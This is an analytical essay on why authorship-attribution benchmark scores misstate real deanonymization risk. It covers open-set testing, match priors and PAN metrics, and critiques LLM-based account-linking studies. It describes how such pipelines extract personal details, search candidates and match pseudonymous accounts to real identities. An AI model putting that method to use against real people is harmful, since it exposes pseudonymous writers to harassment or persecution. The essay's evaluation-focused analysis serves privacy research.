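# Why authorship-attribution benchmark scores mislead about real deanonymization risk

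## What attribution benchmarks test and what unmasking a writer requires

Authorship attribution is the task of choosing the author of a text from a list of candidates. Historians have used it on disputed documents and forensic linguists on anonymous letters, and researchers now apply similar methods to online accounts. Researchers compare these methods on benchmarks, which are collections of texts by known authors, by counting how often each method picks the right one. Those counts also serve as evidence about privacy, because a system that recognises authors could deanonymize a pseudonymous writer by connecting the pseudonym with a real name or with the writer's other accounts.

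The share of people identified varies greatly with the test. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, applied one broad design to several sets of accounts. In one test, their system tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 active users of Hacker News, a discussion forum popular with programmers. At a setting where nine in ten of the names it gave were correct, it found the right account for 54.2% of the people. Another test used 9,781 Reddit users who had posted both in the site's largest film community and in at least one of five smaller ones. The researchers treated each user's activity in the largest community and in the smaller ones as two separate accounts, and the system tried to match them. With nine in ten of its matches again correct, it correctly matched 8.5% of the users.

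The number of candidates cannot explain the gap, since the film test had about a ninth as many. In both tests, every person had a true match to find, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 checked the proposed match. But the profiles contained very different information. LinkedIn profiles gave the system employers, schools and job titles to look for in people's Hacker News comments and bios. Film profiles contained only reviews, each with a title, a date and a rating that a language model had usually guessed from the tone. A user's two halves shared 2.5 film titles on average, and for 48% of users they shared only one. The people differed too, since everyone in the Hacker News group had posted a LinkedIn link in their own bio. Because several conditions changed at once, the two figures don't isolate the effect of any one of them, and neither is a general rate at which language models unmask people.

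### Tasks and methods

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, for example counting how often someone writes "whilst" instead of "while". Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, sort its features into lexical ones (which words, how often), syntactic ones (grammar and sentence structure), semantic ones (meaning and context), structural ones (how the writer organises a text) and content-specific ones such as technical terms. Researchers use these measurements, alone or with other evidence, for three related tasks:

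- Authorship attribution is choosing the author from a list. Did Alexander Hamilton or James Madison write this disputed Federalist paper?
- Authorship verification is deciding whether two texts, or two sets of texts, have the same author. Did one person write both of these stories?
- Account linking is finding the account that belongs to the same person as a given profile or account. Which Hacker News user is the owner of this LinkedIn page?

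The tasks overlap, since a verification system can do attribution by comparing the text with each candidate and picking the one with the highest score. In all of them, the query is the text or account whose author the system has to find, and the candidate pool is the set of people or accounts it searches.

A language model can identify a writer in several ways. It can compare texts, either by extracting stylistic features for another program to analyze or by judging authorship itself. Huang and colleagues describe both uses. It can also match facts and interests that appear in two accounts, such as a city, a former employer or an unusual hobby. Finally, it can name an author from memory. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text with no candidate list and no web access, and the models often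 named the writer.

Most attribution research is about the first of these routes. Lermen and colleagues point out that this research treats a shared topic as a nuisance to control for, whereas their own system relies mainly on what people write about. A benchmark that isolates style leaves out clues such as an employer or a hobby, which may be the first things a real investigator would look at, so its score can understate the risk.

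Lermen and colleagues' system works in four stages. In the extract stage, a language model condenses a person's posts into a short profile of revealing details. The search stage turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for similar profiles, and retrieves the nearest candidates (a hundred in the LinkedIn test). In the reason stage, a language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest person. In the LinkedIn and film tests, a more capable model or a fuller reading then checks that match. The calibrate stage gives each match a confidence level so that the attacker can discard doubtful ones. Reasoning helped most when the attacker could tolerate almost no mistakes. When 99% of the names had to be right, search alone found 4.4% of the LinkedIn users' accounts, while search followed by reasoning found 45.1%.

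### How researchers build a benchmark

Researchers build a benchmark from texts whose authors they know. They set some of the texts aside as queries, hide the author labels on those, and score systems' guesses about who wrote them. Systems may learn from the remaining texts or compare the queries with them.

The best-documented examples come from PAN, a long-running series of shared tasks. Its organisers publish a problem and training data, teams submit software, and the organisers run it on test texts whose labels the teams never see. *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020) describes a task built from English stories on fanfiction.net, where amateurs write new stories set in existing fictional worlds. The organisers used passages of about 21,000 characters and standardised punctuation and white space so that formatting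 would not give an author away. The test set had 10,000 same-author pairs and 6,900 different-author pairs. For each pair, a system returned a probability between 0 and 1 that one person wrote both texts, and a score of exactly 0.5 counted as no answer.

Ten teams entered thirteen systems. One team scored 0.963 overall on a part of the training data it had set aside, but 0.685 on the official test. This drop is a good reason to keep the test answers from entrants, and to be cautious about applying a score from one set of texts to another, even when both come from the same website.

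Benchmark designers also choose how many pairs have the same author. In the 2020 test set, the same person wrote both texts in about 59% of pairs. When someone is trying to unmask a pseudonymous writer, almost every account they could compare with the pseudonymous text belongs to somebody else.

PAN has changed its task from year to year, so a PAN score should be cited with its year. Kestemont, Stamatatos and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Attribution Task at PAN 2019*, describe a task in which systems attributed fan fiction in four languages to authors whose writing they had already been given. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) kept the 2020 training data but tested systems on authors and topics absent from it. PAN called this "open-set" verification, although "unseen-author test" is a clearer name, because every pair still had a definite yes-or-no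 answer. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2022* (2022) had 22,922 pairs from only 112 authors. PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) moved further from fiction, pairing essays, e-mails, interviews and transcribed speech from the Aston 100 Idiolects Corpus.

Other collections supply different kinds of writing. The Blog Authorship Corpus consists of personal posts from blogger.com, in which people tend to return to the same parts of their lives. The Enron e-mails are workplace messages to and from employees of the American energy company Enron, which a federal regulator made public after the company collapsed. They are often brief, and the people writing them know each other and share the same business. *Trends and Challenges in Authorship Analysis* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 studies from 2015 to 2024, of which 59 dealt with attribution alone and 22 with verification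 alone. Datasets such as Blog50, CCAT50 and IMDb62 recur in its tables. The number in each name is the number of authors, so a result on one of these datasets measures how well a method picks one person out of fifty or so.

Researchers use Reddit because its users write under one username for years and across many communities. This lets researchers split a user's history in two and know that both parts belong to one person. Lermen and colleagues split histories by community for the film test. In another test, they split them by time, left a one-year gap between the halves, and compared 5,000 queries against 10,000 candidates. They acknowledge that two halves of one account probably resemble each other more than someone's official account resembles their pseudonymous one.

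### The scores, on ten invented queries

Suppose a system receives ten queries, and the true author of each is in the candidate pool. For each query, the system gives every candidate a score between 0 and 1 and names the top candidate if that score is at least 0.80. Otherwise it abstains.

| Query | True author's score | Best rival's score | True author's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1 | right name |
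| 2 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 1 | right name |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 1 | right name |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 1 | right name |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1 | abstains |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1 | abstains |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 1 | abstains |
| 8 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 2 | wrong name |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 3 | abstains |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 9 | abstains |

Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the true author ranks first. In this example it is seven out of ten, or 70%. Recall at *k* is the share for which the true author is in the first *k* places, and here recall at 3 is 90%. Recall at *k* matters when a person or a stronger model will review the shortlist. In the Reddit test that Lermen and colleagues split by time, the true match was among the first 15 candidates for about 80% of queries. The reasoning stage received only those 15, so the whole system could find the true match for at most about 80% of queries.

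Precision and recall without a *k* depend on the names the system gives. It names someone for five queries and is right on four, so its precision is 80%. Recall is the share of queries with a true match for which it names the right person, which is four out of ten, or 40%. The system abstains on the other five queries, although it ranked the right person first in three of them.

The attacker can move the threshold. At 0.87, the system gives three names, all correct, so precision is 100% and recall is 30%. With no threshold, it must answer every query, and precision and recall both become 70%, the same as top-1 accuracy. Because both measures change with the threshold, Lermen and colleagues report recall at a stated precision. They chose 90% precision as the comparison level for their two headline results, so the difference in difficulty appears in the recall.

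AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a verification metric. It is the probability that a randomly chosen same-author pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-author pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing each of the table's ten true-author scores with each of its ten rival scores gives 100 comparisons, and the true author's score is higher in 68 of them, for an AUC of 0.68. These rivals are the strongest in the pool, and a test with more ordinary different-author pairs would give a higher AUC. The winning system at PAN in 2020 reached 0.969, according to Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, while a simple comparison of four-character sequences reached 0.780. But AUC compares one pair with another, while a search succeeds only if the true author scores higher than every rival in the pool.

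AUC also needs no threshold, so it doesn't measure whether a system withholds an answer when it should. PAN therefore combines it with other measures, including c@1, which gives systems credit for leaving hard cases unanswered, and the Brier score, which tests whether the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten pairs with a score of 0.9 have the same author.

Real results can be as lopsided as the invented ones. Lermen and colleagues gave a language-model agent with web search the Reddit profiles of 25 academics, after removing names and other direct identifiers. It named 13 correctly and 5 wrongly and abstained on 7, for 52% recall at 72% precision. On 36 people from a career-advice community, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly and abstained on 26, for 25% recall at 90% precision. The agent correctly identified about twice the share of people in the academic group as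 in the career group, but more than a quarter of the names it gave for academics were wrong. These samples are tiny, and one more wrong name in the career group would have lowered its precision to 82%.

### Four conditions for unmasking a writer

For an attacker to unmask one particular writer, four things have to hold:

1. Identified writing by that person, or an identified profile, is within the system's reach: in the candidate pool, on the open web or in the model's training data.
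2. The right person ranks first.
3. The system gives the name instead of abstaining.
4. The answer is reliable enough to act on.

Top-1 accuracy measures only how often a system ranks the true author first. The researchers make sure the true author is in the candidate pool, and they count the top-ranked candidate as the system's answer however weak the match is. The score doesn't measure whether anyone could rely on a single answer.

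The first three conditions multiply:

P(right name) = P(within reach) × P(ranks first, if within reach) × P(system answers, if the right person ranks first)

For the ten queries, that is 1 × 0.7 × 4/7, or 40% recall. If only half of such writers had identified writing in the pool, the chance of naming the right writer would fall to 20%, but top-1 accuracy on the benchmark would still be 70%. These figures are also averages over queries. A writer like the one behind query 1 is far more exposed than average, and the writer behind query 10 is far less exposed.

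Lermen and colleagues compared their method with an older one that ranked candidates well but could identify almost no one reliably. They adapted the attack that Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, replacing films with attributes such as employers, cities and programming languages. On the LinkedIn test, the adapted attack ranked the right account first among some 89,000 candidates for 5.1% of people, far better than chance. But its scores hardly separated the right matches from the wrong ones. At 90% precision, its recall was 0.1%, or about one person in the whole test.

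Top-1 accuracy can also understate the risk to a writer. An investigator who has time to check ten people by hand only needs the writer to be among the top ten candidates, so recall at 10 is the better guide in that case.

How reliable an answer has to be depends on who will use it. In the LinkedIn test, 54.2% recall at 90% precision means about 535 right names and 59 wrong ones. At 99% precision, there are about 445 right names and four or five wrong ones. A company that matches forum posts to customer records may accept 90% precision. A government looking for a dissident may punish the wrong person at either level. A writer also can't count on the attacker being careful. Somebody bent on harassment may act on a guess that no researcher would publish, which does harm even if the name is wrong.

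Outside a benchmark, there is no answer key for computing precision. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 interviews with scientists, from a set that the AI company Anthropic had published with some details removed. The agent proposed 11 identities. The researchers had to check them by hand, rejected two because details in the transcripts contradicted the proposed person, and accepted the other nine. They report 82% precision on that basis and say they cannot fully verify it.

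In the LinkedIn and film tests, the correct answers were known because every query had been given a true match in the pool. The paper calls this the best case for the attacker. In practice, the attacker may have no way of knowing whether the writer is in the pool.

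## When the true author may not be among the candidates

In a closed-set test, the true author is always among the candidates, so a system only has to rank them. If that system is given a text by someone outside the candidate pool, it still ranks the candidates and wrongly names the one whose writing is most similar. *Moving Towards Open Set Incremental Learning* (2019) describes this as typical of attribution classifiers, which assign an outsider's text to one of the authors in their training data.

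Suppose that, for the ten invented queries, someone removes every true author from the pool and leaves the rivals. With no threshold, the system gives ten wrong names. With the threshold at 0.80, it names one person, the rival who scored 0.86 on query 8, and abstains on the other nine queries. At 0.87 it names nobody. The closed-set top-1 accuracy is 70% whichever threshold the attacker picks, so it doesn't show how many innocent people the system would name.

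A high confidence figure may not show that the true author is among the candidates. Many classifiers turn their scores into probabilities that add up to 100% across the candidates, so a result of 95% means that one candidate fits much better than the others. This can happen even when none of them fits well.

If only twelve employees could open a leaked document, the leaker is probably one of them, and a closed-set score measures roughly the right thing. But an investigator rarely has a complete list of candidates for a pseudonymous forum account. Historians have the same problem with unsigned articles. *Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (Badirli, Borgo Ton and colleagues, 2019) found that a simple classifier was almost perfect on Victorian texts when the author was always on the list. It concluded that more robust methods were needed when the pool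 of candidates was large and might not include the author.

### Two meanings of "open-set"

In an open-set test, the true author may be missing from the candidate pool, so "none of these" can be the right answer. PAN's 2021 task was called "open-set", but it tested systems on authors and fandoms (the fictional worlds in which fan fiction is set) that were not in the training data. A system can do well on such a test without ever having to reject every candidate on a list.

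Tests on unseen authors matter for privacy because someone who wants to unmask a particular writer will often use a system trained on other people's texts, so a score on familiar authors is likely to be too high. PAN's own results made this problem look small. Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, noted that systems from the 2020 competition had done better on the new test with unfamiliar authors than on the old one with familiar authors. They suspected that the way the data had been split explained this, so they re-split PAN's public 2020 data in five ways, with less and less overlap between training and test texts.

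They tested several systems, including O2D2, which won PAN's 2021 task, and a fine-tuned version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Each score below is the average of four PAN measures, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test authors and fandoms | BERT | O2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both familiar from training | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Mostly familiar, some different-author pairs new | 97.4 | 96.0 |
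| New authors, mostly familiar fandoms | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| New fandoms, some familiar authors | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| Both new | 88.7 | 67.5 |

BERT lost about 7 points between the first row and the last, and O2D2 lost about 29. O2D2's AUC fell from 98.7 to 89.5, so it still usually gave same-author pairs higher scores than different-author pairs. But its F1, which combines precision and recall at the system's chosen threshold, fell from 96.6 to 45.0 because the threshold no longer suited the scores. Brad and colleagues suspect O2D2's calibration step, because the system had scored 80.6 on the validation data for that split. The threshold determines whether the system names anyone, and an attacker who tunes it on one group of writers could have the same trouble with another group.

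The five splits differ in more than whether the authors are new. Keeping the fandoms apart removed about 110,000 training examples, and the last split needed newly sampled pairs. A few authors also appear on both sides of the "new authors" split. The table is good evidence that familiar authors and fandoms raise scores, but it can't show exactly how much each one raises them.

### Letting the system answer "none of these"

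*More than Word Frequencies* (2012) defined open attribution as naming the author if that person is a candidate and rejecting every candidate otherwise, and noted that researchers had rarely addressed it. Its solution needs several texts by the unknown writer. The system attributes each text separately, as if the candidate list were complete. If most of the texts go to one candidate, the system names that person, and if they are scattered across the list, it rejects everyone. This would still fail if the true author were not on the list but wrote much like one of the candidates, because most of the texts would go to that candidate.

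Moshe Koppel, Jonathan Schler and Shlomo Argamon used a related idea in *Authorship attribution in the wild* (2011), where there were thousands of candidates and the author might not be among them. They compared a single text with the candidates many times, using a different random selection of stylistic features each time. They attributed the text to a candidate only if that person was the closest match often enough.

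*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, lists other options: training a model to output "none of the alternatives", having it abstain when its confidence is low, or replacing the single choice with a separate verification question for each candidate. The survey suggests verification when the investigator knows only some of the possible authors.

In 2019, PAN made its attribution task open-set, meaning that the true author might not be among the candidates. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2025) tests the same methods on that year's data with and without such cases. In the paper's own method, a language model rewrites the disputed text in a neutral style. The researchers then measure how well a model can predict the original wording from the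 neutral version and a sample of a candidate's writing. The candidate whose samples improve the prediction most is considered the most likely author.

A closed-set test compares the candidates' scores on the same text, so it doesn't matter if some texts are harder to predict than others. An open-set test needs the same threshold for all texts, but raw scores vary with length, topic and genre. Miralles-González and colleagues therefore standardised the scores for each disputed text by subtracting the average across the candidates' writing and dividing by the spread. They chose the threshold using a small set of held-out texts.

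Their best version got 89.0% of the closed-set cases right and 76.1% of the open-set cases. STAR, an older system that places texts by the same author close together, fell from 76.1% to 59.4%. When the true author was on the list, the best version ranked them equally high in both tests. But the open-set test also required it to decide whether the author was on the list at all, and it scored 75.5 out of 100 on that decision. One weak system went from 41.7% to 42.2%. Open-set accuracy probably overstates how good weak systems are, since they can earn points by rejecting everyone when the author is absent.

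Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, built a test that combines both meanings of "open-set". They regrouped PAN's 2020 fan fiction by author, kept only authors with at least ten texts, and trained their system on 4,000 of those authors. They tested it on 200 others. A hundred were candidates, with three known texts each, and the other hundred were outsiders whose texts the system was supposed to reject. A system can err on such a test by attributing an outsider's text to a candidate, attributing a candidate's text to the wrong candidate, or rejecting a candidate's text.

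They set the system's threshold so that it named someone for between 10% and 50% of the outsiders' texts, then looked for ways to spot the bad decisions. An obvious warning sign is a score close to the threshold. At the strictest setting, where the system named someone for 10% of the outsiders' texts, using that sign to throw out decisions worked slightly worse than throwing them out at random, scoring −0.10 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Their own method, which also considers how ambiguous the text is and how close the candidates are to one another, reached 0.36. Good decisions were therefore hard to tell from bad ones even at the strictest setting.

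### How the match prior changes precision

Suppose an attacker runs a system on many pseudonymous accounts. The share of names that turn out to be right depends partly on how many of those accounts had a match to find. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, with four quantities:

- π, the match prior, is the probability, before any comparison, that the query's author is in the candidate pool.
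- TPR, the true positive rate, is recall, the share of queries with a match that get the right name.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of queries with a match for which the system gives a wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of queries without a match for which the system names someone anyway.

Precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

The numerator is the share of all queries that get the right name, and the denominator is the share that get any name. TPR and FMR are measured only on queries with a match, and FPIR only on queries without one. Researchers can therefore measure the three rates once and calculate the precision for any π.

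The table shows what a system with a TPR of 0.60, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.05 would do with 10,000 queries.

| Match prior | Right names | Wrong names, author in pool | Wrong names, author absent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 500 | 0 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 250 | 250 | 86% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 5 | 495 | 11% |

In every row, the system correctly names 60% of the writers who are in the pool and wrongly names someone for one in 20 of the writers who are not. But when only 1% of the writers are in the pool, the outsiders are so numerous that nearly nine in ten of the names it gives are wrong. To bring precision back to 90% in the last row with the same recall, the attacker would have to cut the FPIR from one in 20 to about one in 6,000.

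A closed-set test contains no outsiders, so it can't measure FPIR. In the LinkedIn test, the system gave about 6% of people a wrong match at the setting with 54.2% recall and 90% precision. LinkedIn has far more members than Hacker News has users, so an attacker starting from ordinary LinkedIn profiles would mostly be looking for accounts that don't exist. If one person in ten had a Hacker News account, and the system gave the other nine a false match at the same 6% rate, precision would fall from 90% to 47%. The real rate for people without accounts could be lower or higher than 6%.

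Even if a system's error rates are the same in a real attack as in a test, its precision falls as the match prior falls. The formula that Lermen and colleagues give implies this, yet they conclude that a name from the system is likely to be right whatever the setting. They argue that their false-positive rate should carry over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often on an average profile than on a test profile. That argument is only about error rates, so it doesn't support their conclusion about precision.

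### The claim about one match in 10,000

Lermen and colleagues ran one experiment in which some queries had no match among the candidates. They used their time-split Reddit test and added 5,000 queries without a match to the 5,000 that had one. From the results, they calculated what the attack's recall would be at 90% precision as matches became rarer. They report at least 9% recall even when only one query in 10,000 has a match. If that is right, a cautious attacker could search a whole platform, where almost nobody has a match, and still identify some of the people who do, so pseudonymous writers have reason to worry about such searches.

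Among a million queries, 100 would have a match, and at 9% recall the system would name nine authors correctly. For 90% precision, it could give only one wrong name across the million queries, so its FPIR would have to be about one in a million.

The experiment had about 5,000 queries without a match. If the system had named someone for even one of them, the estimated FPIR would have been one in 5,000. That is 200 wrong names per million queries against nine right ones, or a precision of about 4%. The paper doesn't report the FPIR, but the calculation can only have given a precision of 90% if the estimate was zero, meaning the system made no such errors at that threshold.

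An observed FPIR of zero also explains why recall levelled off at around 9% as matches became rarer, which Lermen and colleagues found surprising. With zero in the formula, the last term disappears and π cancels out, leaving TPR / (TPR + FMR). Precision then no longer depends on how rare matches are, so by this formula recall would still be around 9% with one match in ten million queries. Any system would show a plateau like this once its observed FPIR reached zero.

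Zero errors in 5,000 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true FPIR as high as 0.0006, because a run of 5,000 queries at that rate would still have no errors about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million queries would produce about 600 wrong names along with the nine right ones, for a precision of about 1.5%. The experiment's result is consistent with both that precision and one of 90%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, researchers would need to run about three million queries whose true author is not among the candidates and get no errors.

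The result does support the more modest claim that the system can reach 90% precision at 9% recall when roughly 6% or more of the queries have a match. At that recall, it ranked some 450 true matches above all 5,000 outsiders. The 6% figure uses the same 95% bound and ignores wrong names given to people who did have a match. An attacker might reach that share by first narrowing the search to people with a good chance of being in the pool, such as members of two closely related forums.

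The researchers write that the measure has high variance when π is small and that accurate estimates would take many more runs than they could afford. Repeating the attack on the same accounts would average out some of the randomness in the model's answers, but it would not add new outsiders. They also left out their strongest attack, which had 67.3% recall at 90% precision when every query had a match. The stronger of the two attacks they did test had 47.8% recall under the same conditions. The omitted attack sorts the proposed matches by comparing them with one another, so the formula can't be applied afterwards because the result for one query depends on which others are in the batch. The researchers call their broader conclusion, that such attacks can find the few identifiable people in a hard setting, a conjecture.

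In their appendix, the researchers ranked all 10,000 queries by similarity to their closest candidate, to see whether the queries with a match would rise to the top. The ranking was barely better than random. When a query did have a match, the closest candidate was the right person about 60% of the time, so similarity was useful for choosing among candidates but almost useless for telling whether the right one was there. That makes an error-free top group of 450 matches harder to explain, since the attacks in this experiment lacked the separate calibration stage. A ranking that is poor overall can still have no errors in its top few percent, but nobody can check whether this one did without the error counts.

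### How PAN scores abstention

Two of PAN's verification measures treat unanswered pairs differently. The first, c@1, gives credit for them as if the system would have got the same share of them right as it did of the whole test:

c@1 = (correct + unanswered × correct / total) / total

The second is F0.5u, which concentrates on "same author" answers. In the formula below, TP is the number of same-author pairs that the system recognises, FN is the number it wrongly calls different, FP is the number of different-author pairs it wrongly calls the same, and U is the number of pairs it leaves unanswered:

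F0.5u = 1.25·TP / (1.25·TP + 0.25·(FN + U) + FP)

Each unanswered pair counts as a missed match, even if the two texts had different authors. A false "same author" answer carries four times the penalty of a miss.

Suppose a test has 100 pairs of texts, and both texts in half of the pairs are by the same author. A system that answers every pair, with 40 right and 10 wrong in each half, scores 0.80 on both c@1 and F0.5u. If it instead leaves 10 pairs blank in each half, five of which it would have got right, it has 70 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 blanks. Its c@1 rises to 0.84 because it avoids ten errors and still gets some credit for the blanks. Its F0.5u falls to just under 0.80 because the blanks count against it.

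*O2D2* (Boenninghoff, Nickel and Kolossa, 2021) shows the same pattern on real data. The researchers added a second neural network to their verification system to detect pairs that it could not decide. The new network mostly flagged pairs that the original system had given a probability between 0.3 and 0.7. On their validation data, the full system left 9% of pairs unanswered. Its c@1 rose from 92.5 to 94.8 but its F0.5u fell from 92.1 to 90.0, so whether abstaining improved the system depends on which measure a reader prefers.

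Neither measure reliably shows how a system performs when the true author is absent. Every pair in PAN's test has a right answer, so a system that leaves a pair undecided has failed to give it. In an open-set search, naming nobody is the right answer when the writer is outside the candidate pool, and it deserves full credit. The weights also penalize false accusations too lightly for a search with few matches. F0.5u weights a false accusation four times as heavily as a miss, but at a match prior of 1%, 99 writers are outside the pool for every one inside it, and the system could falsely accuse someone in each of those 99 cases.

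### When the system has to find its own candidates

In the tests so far, the researchers supplied the candidate pool. A real attacker may have to search for candidates, and that search can miss the true author. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open-World Authorship Attribution*, tested this with anonymous research papers. They collected five papers by each of 300 authors, mostly in computer vision, and used each author's most recent paper as the query.

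Their system works in two stages. First, a language model generates search terms from the anonymous paper, from general to specific, and the system collects as candidates the names on the papers that a scholarly search engine returns. It adds the authors whom the anonymous paper cites, because researchers often cite themselves. Then a language model compares the candidates with the paper on features such as writing style and overlap in citations, and picks one.

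The best search put the true author among the candidates for 60.7% of the papers. Most of that came from the reference lists, since self-citations alone found 55.3% of the authors and search terms alone found 15.7%. Forum posts have no reference lists, so we can't assume the same rate for pseudonymous accounts, which may contain other clues to search for.

Tan and colleagues report up to 44.3% accuracy for the second stage. But when the search had missed the true author, they added that person's other papers to the pool by hand before running this stage. The 44.3% is therefore a closed-set score, which applies to an attacker whose candidate list already includes the true author. When the system ran from start to finish without this help, it named the right author for 11.6% to 18.7% of the papers, depending on the language model.

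Multiplying the success rates of the two stages doesn't give the full result either. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the search found 56.3% of the authors and the second stage picked the right one 41.3% of the time. The product is 23%, but the measured figure was about 18%. The model may have identified the true author more easily when the researchers had given it several of that person's papers.

The system also cannot abstain, so about four in five of the names given by the best model were wrong. Lermen and colleagues let their web-search agent decline to answer, and it did much better on a different kind of query. Given edited profiles of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, it named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for 67% recall at 90% precision. The researchers note that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

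Both experiments used people who could be found online. Tan and colleagues excluded authors with fewer than five first-author papers to ensure there was enough material online, and all 338 Hacker News users had a public LinkedIn page. Because neither experiment included writers with no identified writing or profile on the web, neither measured how often a web search for such a writer would name someone else.

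## How scores change with the number of candidates

Even when the true author is in the candidate pool, a system's score depends on how many other people are in it. Random guessing is right half the time with two candidates and once in 100,000 tries with 100,000. A score of 20% is worse than guessing between two people but 20,000 times better than guessing among 100,000.

Chance is harder to see in tests that count texts instead of people. In *AIDBench*, Wen, Guo and Zhang (2024) mixed ten machine-learning papers by each of two, five or ten authors. They picked one paper as the query and asked language models which of the others shared an author with it. With two authors, nine of the 19 other papers were right answers, so a random pick was right 47% of the time, and a random list of five contained a right answer 98% of the time. When they instructed GPT-3.5-turbo to ignore topic, its list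 of five contained a right answer 87% of the time, a score that looks strong but is below chance.

GPT-4-turbo did better under the same instructions. Its top choice was right 83% of the time with two authors and 53% with five, where chance was 18%. The researchers tested only ten groups of authors at each size, and the standard deviation between groups was 32 points for two authors and 23 for five, so the real drop could be much smaller or larger.

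In a bigger test, an embedding search narrowed 50 papers to ten, or 200 papers to 50, before the language model chose from them. GPT-4-turbo's score fell from 54% with 50 papers to 40% with 200, while the score for search alone fell from 46% to 10%. These results give little idea of what would happen among thousands of candidates, because even 200 papers is a tiny pool compared with a forum, and the models are now old.

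### If all writers were equally identifiable

A simple model shows why small pools can mislead. Suppose that each wrong candidate has the same probability p of scoring higher than the true author, independently of the others. The true author ranks first only if all N − 1 wrong candidates score lower:

P(ranks first) = (1 − p)^(N − 1)

Suppose each wrong candidate independently has a probability p = 0.001 of outscoring the true author. The true author then ranks first 95% of the time among 50 candidates, 37% among 1,000 and 0.005% among 10,000. The system compares texts equally well in all three pools, but the average number of wrong candidates who outscore the true author is p × (N − 1), where N is the number of candidates. That average rises from about 0.05 to 1 and then to 10.

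A system can therefore score almost perfectly on a verification benchmark and still be useless for search. If scores are comparable across queries, the AUC in this example is 1 − p, or 0.999, but the system would almost never rank the right person first among 10,000 candidates. The winner at PAN 2020 had an AUC of 0.969. If its errors were spread evenly over writers, it would rank the true author first about 21% of the time among 50 candidates and almost never among 1,000.

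Face recognition has the same problem. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes how adding people to a gallery of faces hardly changes the scores of true matches but raises the scores of wrong ones, because a larger gallery is more likely to contain a lookalike.

### Why measured scores fall more slowly

Real writers vary in how easy they are to identify. Suppose half of a group have p = 0.000001, because they write about an unusual job in an unusual way, and the other half have p = 0.01. The table compares this mixed group with one in which everyone has p = 0.001.

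| Candidates | Everyone at p = 0.001 | Mixed group: distinctive half | Mixed group: ordinary half | Mixed group: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 100% | 61% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 0.004% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 0% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 37% | 0% | 18% |

The average for the mixed group hardly changes between 1,000 and 10,000 candidates. With 1,000 candidates, the ordinary writers are already unlikely to rank first, and 10,000 candidates are still too few to keep the distinctive writers from ranking first. The 50% average doesn't match any writer's own chance of ranking first, since at 10,000 candidates that chance is close to 100% for half the writers and close to 0% for the other half.

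A small benchmark can also rank two systems in the wrong order. If the columns describe two systems, the one with p = 0.001 for everyone scores higher at 50 candidates (95% against 81%) and has the higher AUC (0.999 against 0.995). At 10,000 candidates, it identifies none of the writers, while the other still identifies half of them.

*Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems* (Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini, 2017) proves a general version of this result and gives authorship as one of its uses. Expected accuracy with N candidates is the average of (1 − p)^(N − 1) over all queries, however p varies between them. The proof assumes that the candidates are a random sample from one population and that the system scores each candidate separately. A search that compares fixed embeddings meets the second condition, but a language model that reads a shortlist side by side doesn't,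 because its score for one candidate can depend on who else is on the list.

*On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012), which used 100,000 blogs, provides the best historical evidence that writers differ this much. In a blog post about the experiment, *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), Arvind Narayanan put the previous limit for purely stylistic methods at about 300 authors. His team removed a few posts, typically three, from one blog, treated them as anonymous, and ranked all the blogs by their similarity to those posts. They used about 1,200 features that had little to do with a post's subject, such as the frequency of capitalised words.

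Among 100,000 blogs, the right one ranked first about 20% of the time and was in the top 20 about 35% of the time. If all the bloggers had been equally identifiable, a top-1 score of 20% would imply that each wrong blog had about a 0.000016 chance of outranking the right one. An average of 1.6 wrong blogs would then have ranked above the right one, which would almost always have made the top 20. In fact it was missing 65% of the time, so some queries were much easier to match than others. Some of that variation may come from which posts the researchers happened to remove, as well as from differences between the bloggers.

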